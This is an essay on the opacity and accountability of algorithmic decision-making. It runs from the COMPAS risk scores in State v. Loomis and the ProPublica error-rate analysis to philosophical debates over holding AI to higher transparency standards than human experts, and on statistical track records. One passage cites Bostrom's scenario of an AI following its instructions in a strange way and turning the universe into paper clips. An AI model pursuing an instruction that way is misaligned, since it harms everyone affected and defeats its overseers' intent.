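Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, had designed it to help corrections staff decide on supervision and treatment. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

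Loomis scored high on all three of the program's scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent offending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that defendants have a right to accurate sentencing information and that he could not check the score's accuracy. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions with the answers that Northpointe's program had used. He could have challenged the entry giving him 12 earlier arrests, for example. But he could not find out how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score, because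 Northpointe treated these as trade secrets.

The two sides could not agree on what COMPAS did with a defendant's sex. Loomis believed being male raised his score, while the state said the program only compared men with other men. An expert witness for Loomis testified that judges did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down without giving a reason. Abrahamson, who had dissented from that decision, wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get".

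The court allowed judges to go on looking at COMPAS scores, but with restrictions:

- They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community.
- They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- Any report containing a score must carry written warnings. These state that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies raise concerns about race, that nobody has completed a study checking the scores against a Wisconsin population, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

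Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, since relying means depending on it.

These restrictions limit how judges may use the score without making it easier to understand. They are also hard to apply. The score adds nothing if a judge's other reasons justify the sentence, and is decisive if they don't. A score could still have an effect by making a judge more confident. The sentencing judge said that this one had reinforced conclusions drawn from other facts, but also that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. That may be true, but the judge was explaining the decision after the fact, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt that people can tell what influenced their decisions.

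The sentencing judge remained responsible for the sentence and had to explain it and face an appeal, but nobody had a similar duty for the score. The ruling did not require Northpointe to explain or correct anything, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had adopted COMPAS in 2012 without first completing a study of how well it worked in the state. This gap in public accountability differs from the one Matthias described, because COMPAS applied a method that Northpointe had fixed in advance, which gave the company enough control to answer for the score.

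### What the error rates showed

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and then looked up who had been arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The table gives their results and the overall rearrest rates calculated from their counts.

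| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and its defenders pointed to the last row, which shows that the label predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

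Both descriptions are accurate, because a test can treat two groups alike in some respects and differently in others. Suppose that, in either of two groups, a test catches 70% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In a group of 1,000 where half will be rearrested, it correctly flags 350 people. For these to be 60% of everyone flagged, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, or 47%. In a group of 1,000 where 40% will be rearrested, it correctly flags 280 people and wrongly flags about 187 of the other 600, or 31%. False alarms are therefore more common in the group with more rearrests. An imperfect test cannot equalise all three percentages while the groups' rearrest rates differ.

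Rearrest is also only a stand-in for crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the scores and the outcomes used to check them will share that distortion. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem affects all prediction from an unequal past, including the subjective predictions judges have always made. In her view, some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and the state should not use those risks to justify coercion.

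ProPublica did all this without seeing the formula. Its journalists needed only a track record, made up of the scores, the defendants' race and what happened afterwards. Publishing the formula would have helped explain the disparity, but nobody could have worked out the error rates from it alone.

### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

Julia Dressel, a computer science student at Dartmouth College, and her professor Hany Farid asked in 2018 whether COMPAS was better than ordinary people at the same task. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, against 65.2%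 for COMPAS. The difference was not statistically significant.

The crowd and the program agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only 55%. So they tended to be wrong about the same people, and both misjudged roughly 185 defendants. Their racial disparities were also similar. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports false alarm rates close to 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white defendants, for both the crowd and the program. Dressel says in Dartmouth College's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018) that the disparities arise because black Americans are more likely to have a criminal record, so predictions based on past convictions put more of them in the higher-risk groups.

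Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which collected 137 pieces of information on each defendant. Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, replied that COMPAS used only six of these for its predictions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That makes the comparison less dramatic but also suggests that the secret method was fairly simple.

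In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected to the comparison with people, arguing that the study had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only facts that help to predict rearrest, while a judge has to pick these out from a lot of irrelevant material. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Even so, participants answering individually were slightly less accurate than COMPAS, a statistically significant difference.

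In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions they got almost the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked about rearrest for violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people who received feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. The 89% sounds better than it is, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested would score the same.

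Rankings give a fairer comparison. In one set of cases with fuller descriptions, the half of the defendants that participants without feedback considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for a widely used risk checklist and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model. So Dressel and Farid's result does not show that untrained people generally predict as well as formulas, and the later findings fit Meehl's much better. The result for simple formulas has held up well, though. On the original data, Lin and colleagues' model used only the five facts that participants saw and was right 68% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS.

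### If Northpointe had published the formula

Publishing the COMPAS formula would have removed most of the opacity in Loomis's case. COMPAS was hard to follow mainly because its formula was secret. Secrecy is the simplest of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and nothing about COMPAS was essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. With the formula, Loomis could have found out whether being male raised his score and how much each arrest had added to it.

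But publication would have removed only one of the five warnings the court required, the one about secrecy. It would not have shown whether the scores were accurate in Wisconsin, reduced the racial disparity, or made the program suitable for sentencing. Most of the accountability complaint would therefore have remained, including the fact that nobody had a duty to answer for a wrong score.

Suppose a study in Wisconsin had found that COMPAS was right 95% of the time, with similar error rates for black and white defendants. The judge would then have had good reason to believe the score, even if no one could follow how it was produced. But Loomis would still have had grounds to complain, because one defendant in twenty would get a wrong prediction, and he would have no way to show that he was among them. He cited *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a death penalty case in which a plurality of the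 US Supreme Court objected to a sentence based partly on information that the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain".

That complaint is about what a court owes a defendant, and it matters less in other settings. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, points out that medicine accepts treatments that do well in trials even if nobody knows exactly how they work, while the legitimacy of some decisions depends on an open process as well as a good result. In this case, the state could have made the process open by using a published formula based on age and previous convictions, which was about as accurate in the Florida data. Loomis could then have checked the calculation himself.

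A better record would not have settled who was responsible for the remaining errors, either. Matthias made this point about his lifts. The stranded executive can know that 97% of them run almost perfectly and still not know who should answer for the failure of hers. Wrong scores are also harder to notice than broken lifts. If a judge imprisons someone who would have stayed out of trouble, that person has little chance to prove it, and the mistake may never appear in the program's record.

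## Whether human decisions are any more transparent (2018–2023)

Eric Loomis could not see how COMPAS had scored him or how the judge had reasoned. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) generalized this sort of comparison and argued that critics were asking AI to be more transparent than any person is.

One report that Zerilli and colleagues criticized came from a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee thought nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean waiting until someone found a way to explain them. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine, law and finance, even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues replied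 that human decision-makers in the same fields could not meet this standard.

### The double-standard argument

In outline, the argument is this:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque. They often don't know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give are often post hoc.
2. People still accept human decisions as transparent enough if the decision-maker gives ordinary reasons for them.
3. AI systems can come with explanations that are at least as informative as those reasons.
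4. The amount of transparency to require depends on what is at stake in a decision, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
5. So it is a mistake to require more transparency from AI than from a person making the same decision.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support the first step, and Zerilli and colleagues add examples from official decisions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one. A review of research on prejudicial news coverage found that it affects judges about as much as jurors. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so a case can depend on an impression that nobody else is likely to re-examine. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, an idea that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues later tested in experiments.

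They define a good enough explanation using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explaining behaviour. Suppose Mary stays at home on a Saturday night. A physicist could in principle describe the particles in her body, and a biologist could describe how her brain works as a mechanism. A friend would say that she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. The friend mentions only Mary's beliefs and aims, but most people would want this explanation, and nobody expects a judge to explain a verdict by describing brain processes either.

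Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should, like the friend's, name the main factors and how much each one counted, and leave out the inner mechanism. In one of their examples, borrowed from a study of how fair people find such explanations, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She can act on this, but a complete list of the model's internal values would be useless to her.

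The paper supports a legal right to an explanation and objects only to the kind of explanation that critics demand. It also allows an exception, in that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because people rarely accept a judge's reasons alone. They also rely on public hearings, appeals and the other judges on a panel. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these safeguards achieve much, because appeals are narrow and groups can be too easily satisfied with a poor justification. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives almost no reason. But they admit that an informal queue is very different from a public committee.

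They also consider an objection close to the accountability explanation. A person who makes a mistake risks dismissal, disgrace, a fine or prison, while an algorithm faces no such penalties, so perhaps it should be more transparent to compensate. They reply that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine starts with an advantage because it has no such motives.

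This answer applies to bribery or spite, but penalties also make honest people more careful. Even if the machine has no motives, the company selling it does. Northpointe, for example, had a commercial reason to keep its formula secret. The answer also deals only with consequences, which are one part of accountability. If an insurer overcharges a driver by mistake, the driver needs someone with a duty to correct the error.

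### When beliefs and aims do not explain enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people:

- Someone needs an explanation of how the system's design produced the result, as when a system malfunctions.
- The system is a "proper black box". People have no access to its reasons, so nobody can give a genuine explanation in terms of beliefs and aims.

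Their example of a malfunction is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent the wrong angle, the software pushed the nose down. Explained in terms of beliefs and aims, the software believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation, but it leaves out the reliance on a single sensor, which engineers had to know about to prevent another crash.

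People sometimes need this kind of explanation for human behaviour too. If a neurological condition makes someone swear at strangers, the condition explains the swearing better than any wish to insult them. But Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that engineers can often inspect and change software in ways that nobody can with a brain. They add that people are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what other people do, because they choose how to design it. They conclude that a higher standard of transparency for algorithms should be the default, though other considerations could override it, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system.

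The argument is convincing for accident investigators, but it doesn't show that passengers or loan applicants need the same details. Zerilli and colleagues could probably accept most of it, since they were mainly concerned with what to tell the people a decision affects. The argument is also partly about accountability. Matthias thought designers lose responsibility as they lose control over what a machine learns, whereas Günther and Kasirzadeh think the control designers do have obliges them to make the machine open to inspection.

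To illustrate a proper black box, they imagine a neural network that detects dogs in 1,200-pixel pictures. The deciding factor might be one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of a second pixel's value, then multiplied by a third pixel's value and the cube root of a fourth's. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Perhaps the network would have found a dog in one picture if a certain pixel had been blue, but the same pixel may make no difference in the next picture. Dennett counts something as a belief only if it helps to predict what the system will do, so this fact about the pixel doesn't count as one. Another program could produce a readable approximation of the network's reasons, but nobody could check whether it was faithful, because they would have to compare it with the original reasons, which they can't understand.

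If such systems exist, the third step of the double-standard argument fails for them, but it is less clear that a higher standard of transparency follows. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must rely on design explanations in these cases, but for the dog detector this would mean the formula with the seventh power in it. Requiring more transparency than anyone can supply would in practice ban these systems. Human hunches create a similar difficulty. A radiologist who calls a patient back because something feels wrong can't cite a belief about the image either, and hospitals do not forbid her to act on the feeling.

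### Familiar mistakes and strange ones

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are, but he argues that it is opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, because they evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

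Hill's most dramatic example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that an AI might find a strange way of following its instructions and turn the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would do that, however opaque. A more ordinary worry is that an AI system could learn racism from its data and develop new forms of it that are harder to spot. Hill denies that he is applying a double standard, because he would also not want to leave decisions to a new kind of human that evolved as fast and in as many directions as AI.

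Mistakes are easier to catch when they follow a known pattern. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each miss 10 out of every 100 cancers. Eight of the radiologist's ten are in women with dense breast tissue. The hospital knows this and gives all such women an extra scan, which finds six of the eight, so only four cancers go undetected. The AI system's ten misses follow no pattern that anyone has noticed, so the hospital doesn't know whom to scan again, and all ten go undetected. The patients are safer with the radiologist, even though the two readers are equally accurate and may be equally opaque.

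Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent, but the example supports more testing just as well. If tests showed that most of the system's misses came from one make of X-ray machine, the hospital could have a radiologist check every image from those machines, even if nobody understood the model. But the tests would have to be repeated for each new version, since a changed model may make different mistakes.

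Hill may also overstate the contrast. Clinicians' judgments vary from day to day, while a model that is no longer updated can be very consistent. AI mistakes are also not always strange. In Dressel and Farid's study, COMPAS and a crowd of untrained people misjudged many of the same defendants. Hill's objection is stronger for large neural networks than for simple formulas, and for new systems than for those with long, detailed records.

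### What giving a reason commits a person to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the claim that human reasons and AI explanations are equally informative. In his view, people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves to acting on it in future. He imagines a recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of work experience and soon afterwards makes decisions that contradict this reason. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her on some days and not on others. People generally try to act on the reasons they have given, so others can use those reasons to predict what they will do.

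This can work even if the stated reason was false at first. Perhaps the recruiter rejected the applicant because she disliked the applicant's accent, but said the problem was experience. She may then start paying attention to experience, which would make her explanation more accurate over time. It would still be false for the first rejection.

Many AI explanations come from a second program that has no influence on the first. One well-known program, LIME, makes small changes to the information going into an opaque model, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple approximation to the results. Peters describes a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in a set of records where ethnicity and age are correlated. The explanation program might report that the model used age. This would often predict the model's output correctly, but it would be wrong about the reason, and repeating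 it would never make the model start using age. It would stay wrong until a programmer noticed. (Language models, which can produce both a decision and the reasons for it, are a different case.)

The difference matters to someone who wants to apply again. If the rejected applicant spends a year gaining the experience he was told he lacked, the recruiter will find it awkward to turn him down for a different reason. But an AI system's explanation may have been wrong, in which case he may have spent the year fixing something that hadn't affected the decision.

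Peters also answers the problem of hunches, arguing that experts often learn a skill through explicit reasons and practise it until it becomes automatic. A doctor may therefore be certain of a diagnosis but no longer remember why. Other people examined and accepted those reasons earlier, which is rarely true of the patterns that a neural network finds in data. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in much the same way. His answer also doesn't cover every good hunch, because some of the signs that Kahneman and Klein's intensive care nurses had picked up were new to the medical literature, so nobody could have taught the nurses to look for them.

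He did not claim that people are always more transparent than AI. People can be weak-willed, and he knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

### Defending a choice one never made

Both sides draw some of their evidence from experiments on "choice blindness". In the original 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 26% of these swaps, according to In-Mind's *It's your choice!*, and when they missed one, they readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

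The trick also works on moral and political opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a moral survey, and 69% of participants missed at least one change (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012). Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants detected at most 22% of the changes.

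The philosopher Cameron Buckner used the face experiments to argue that people are about as opaque as neural networks. Peters replies that the experiments show people can fail to notice they are defending a choice they didn't make, but end too early to show whether people bring their later choices into line with the reasons they gave. He cites follow-up studies in which people seem to do this.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked 40 people to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. When the first round had involved no trick, people picked the same face again 93% of the time. When the researchers had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one without the participant noticing, people returned to their original choice only 44% of the time, so in just over half of these cases they chose the face they had first rejected. Peters,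 citing an earlier study, writes that participants "kept selecting" the face they had defended. These figures suggest that the tendency is real but much weaker than his wording implies.

His best evidence comes from a study of political attitudes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people to mark on a line how far they agreed with 12 political statements. Each participant then went over four of the answers with the experimenter, but the survey software had moved two of them to the other side of the line. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers, while the rest also had to explain them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The researchers asked about the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many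 answers were then on the opposite side from the participant's original view.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that the participant accepted | 73% | 41% |
| Altered answers that the participant corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Answers that nobody had altered | 11% | 12% |

Giving reasons increased the effect. A few minutes later, compared with answers that participants had corrected, accepted answers had moved about 17 points on a 100-point scale when people had only confirmed them and about 26 points when they had also explained them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

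Other studies are less favourable to Peters. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment with faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 20% of the responses from people who had missed a swap implied a significant change in preference, while 62% were consistent with the original preference.

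Even the favourable results do not quite test his claim. The participants answered the same question twice, but a recruiter's reason is supposed to predict how she will treat a different applicant. No one criticised the participants for changing their minds, either. They may have been consistent because they misremembered their first answer or had talked themselves into the new one. The experiments make it plausible that giving a reason can change later judgments, but they don't show that the fear of criticism is responsible.

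Peters infers, mainly from everyday life, that most people live up to their reasons most of the time, because others don't have to criticise them for inconsistency very often. Such criticism may also be rare because few people keep track. Rejected applicants rarely find out who got the job, and the recruiter may never have to explain two similar cases to the same person.

### Who stands behind the explanation

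If Peters is right, the reasons people give for their decisions are informative partly because people are accountable for what they say. The recruiter's reason helps the applicant predict her next decision because other people can hold her to it. If nobody remembers what she said, or nobody can challenge her, the applicant learns much less from it. Opacity and missing accountability are therefore not independent explanations of why people distrust a judgment. Someone who never has to answer to anyone also becomes harder to understand, because their reasons are a poorer guide to what they will decide next.

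This suggests a way to make AI explanations more useful without making the model easier to follow. Peters compares one person with one AI system and sets aside combinations of the two. But a company, unlike its model, can make commitments. The car insurer could promise its cheapest rate to anyone who cuts their night driving to 10%, whatever the model recommends next year. Suppose 300 drivers do this, and 60 still wouldn't qualify under the model. Without the promise, those 60 would have changed their habits for nothing, but now the insurer has to give them the cheapest rate. If each discount costs it £200, the faulty explanation costs it £12,000, which is a good reason to test explanations before sending them out.

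The drawback of the promise is that the insurer must sometimes overrule a model that may be right about the risk. Peters makes a similar point about letting explanation programs control the models they describe. Opaque models are useful because they are more accurate than simple rules, and forcing them to follow a simple rule would remove that advantage.

He also warns that human-style explanations can mislead. People are used to reasons that come with a commitment, so they may assume one where none exists. Telling them that the system is not bound by its explanations would correct this, but might also put them off highly accurate systems. A company that bound itself to its system's explanations would have less to warn people about.

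### Certifying AI systems as experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that both sides should be comparing AI with experts instead of ordinary people. An ordinary person making an important decision should be able to explain it in terms most people can follow. Experts often can't do this for laypeople, who are right to defer to them anyway, as Hardwig argued. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they don't understand because institutions train and license doctors and can revoke their licences.

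In Ross's view, people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and something like a medical licence could do the same job. She adapts Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer to experts into three conditions for using opaque AI where it could do significant harm:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale at which the opaque system will perform it. This rules out replacing people or simpler models that already do the job on that scale.
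2. Transparent models are not practically capable of the task. This rules out an opaque system if an equally good transparent one exists, or if researchers could build one in time.
3. People cannot explain the system satisfactorily in the time available. This rules out systems that are opaque only because nobody has put enough effort into explaining them.

She accepts that many opaque systems already in use may fail these conditions. COMPAS would probably fail the second and third, because a two-variable formula did about as well and Northpointe could have explained its method but chose not to.

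The first condition seems too strict. Radiologists already read all the mammograms in many screening programmes, so the condition would exclude an AI system there even if it found more cancers. Ross proposes a separate test that handles this case better, because a system that clearly outperformed radiologists could pass it. The test depends on whether the decision could significantly affect people's welfare, whether a transparent process could perform the task equally well, and whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task at all.

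Institutions such as medical licensing are harder to copy for AI, because licensing earned its reputation over a long time, while opaque AI has what Ross calls a "short and checkered past". She suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of years. This is not a good substitute, because repeated passes through the training data give a system no record with new cases, just as rereading a textbook gives a medical student no experience treating patients.

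Her other suggestion is to build several opaque systems for the same task, with different designs and training data, and see whether their outputs agree. This is more promising, but systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Goldman raised a similar problem about human experts.

A certificate would also need regular checks. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish between auditing a decision-maker's qualifications and its continuing performance, and they want both for sensitive work such as medical screening and parole. A doctor's licence covers one person, who changes slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, so the certificate should apply to a particular version.

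Human certification also relies on examining a candidate's reasoning, which opaque systems do not allow. Medical examiners can ask a student to justify a diagnosis, and they know enough to judge the answer. Hardwig's chain of deference had to end with someone who had the evidence. With an opaque AI system there may be no such person, so examiners would have to certify it almost entirely on how often it had been right.

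## Trusting a system on its results (2018–2026)

Doctors have long accepted treatments because of their results. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and still can't say for certain why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used drugs like these to argue that hospitals can reasonably use an opaque AI system if careful tests show that it works.

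London also pointed out that explanations in medicine are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. They could explain exactly why they operated this way, but following the theory left patients worse off, and clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

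London thinks that tests should count for more than explanations where doctors know little about causes. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate system misses more disease. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable systems against this charge. One difficulty for London is that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors act on its warnings. Suppose an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a transparent one finds 85. If doctors dismiss a tenth of the opaque system's correct warnings because they can't see the reasons for them, but act on all of the transparent system's, the opaque system helps 81 patients and the transparent one helps 85.

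The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition after trials that measure what happens to patients, while many tests of AI measure only whether its output matches a known answer. London wanted both kinds of test, and wanted each system used only for the tasks on which it had passed. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) extends the comparison, proposing that testers assess a whole package, including the model's purpose, its performance and the limits within which it is reliable.

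### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) had already set out a general theory of this kind for computer simulations, in response to Humphreys's point that nobody can follow a large simulation from beginning to end. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For Durán and Formanek, the process is a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

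They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. To find out which kind of machine they have, researchers can use four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
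- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether different models of the same thing agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they put more weight on verification and validation.

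Only the history is a track record in the ordinary sense, though validation can add to one. Much of the other evidence concerns how people built and checked the system. A good score is therefore not enough under this theory. But the theory creates a regress, because each source of evidence has to be reliable too. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers will give misleading results if the program supplying them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

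In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system is reliable. They doubt that using a second program to explain the first would help, because staff would then need a reason to trust the second.

Durán and Jongsma also say that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Among doctors who believe the warning and are trying to be safe, some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

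### What the theory leaves out

Véliz and three Oxford colleagues replied the same year in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that Durán and Jongsma say their theory does not require transparency but also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. They also argued that facts and values are hard to separate in medicine. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a value judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth. If neither doctor nor patient can see that judgment, the patient may accept a treatment that conflicts with her own values.

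In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma did not explain the puzzling sentence. They said that their list of evidence was unranked and open to additions, and that trust comes in degrees. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to apply. A hospital whose system has excellent validation but a short history cannot tell from an unranked list whether it has enough evidence.

A system can also be reliable without its users having grounds to think so. A nurse who picks a thermometer from a box of unchecked ones may happen to get an accurate one, but she has no good reason to believe its reading. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that responsible users need reasons of their own, which typically depend on institutions dividing up the work of checking. They add that nobody can assess a system's reliability without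 considering who uses it and what is at stake. Patients and loan applicants usually lack the skills to do this checking, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns it to developers and to the authorities that make the decisions. A track record is therefore useful to most people only if someone else has a duty to compile it honestly.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a good score is not enough to justify believing a system's output. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photos, where guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies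 that its output justifies believing anyone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no basis for that belief.

If the two sets of photos came from different sources, the network could have scored well by recognising the source rather than any difference between the people. But Durán rejects the network mainly because of what people already know about faces and crime, which is a kind of understanding of the subject rather than of the network. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes a similar point about astronomy, where researchers can judge an opaque tool by its performance because they use it within a body of physics they understand. Kahneman and Klein likewise wanted evidence of a stable link between clues and outcomes before trusting a hunch.

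### How much a clean record proves

If researchers check a system's answers in n independent cases and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n when n is large. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

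Three hundred cases without a mistake support the claim that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, because a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would do this only 4.9% of the time. Thirty cases without a mistake support only a rate under 10%, and supporting a rate under 0.1% takes 3,000. If the system makes one mistake in n cases, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate under 1% then takes about 475 cases.

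This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what else people know, including how they heard about the record. If 100 companies each test a system with a true error rate of 1% on 300 cases, about five of them will find no errors by luck, and buyers may hear only from those five. Even an error rate below 1% may not be good enough, since it still allows up to 1,000 wrong results in a screening programme of 100,000 people.

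The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, that every error is detected, and that the next case is of the same kind as the 300. The table shows how much weaker the conclusion becomes in some ordinary situations.

| What is true of the 300 clean cases | Error rate they can rule out |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and any error would have come to light | Above 1% |
| They are ten scans each from 30 patients, and the system is always right or wrong on all ten | Above 10% |
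| Only one error in four would have come to light | Above 4% |
| Only 100 of them tested the current version | Above 3% for this version |
| Only 30 of them came from patients like this one | Above 10% for such patients |

Dependent errors also matter after testing, because a model's blind spot affects patients in every hospital that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

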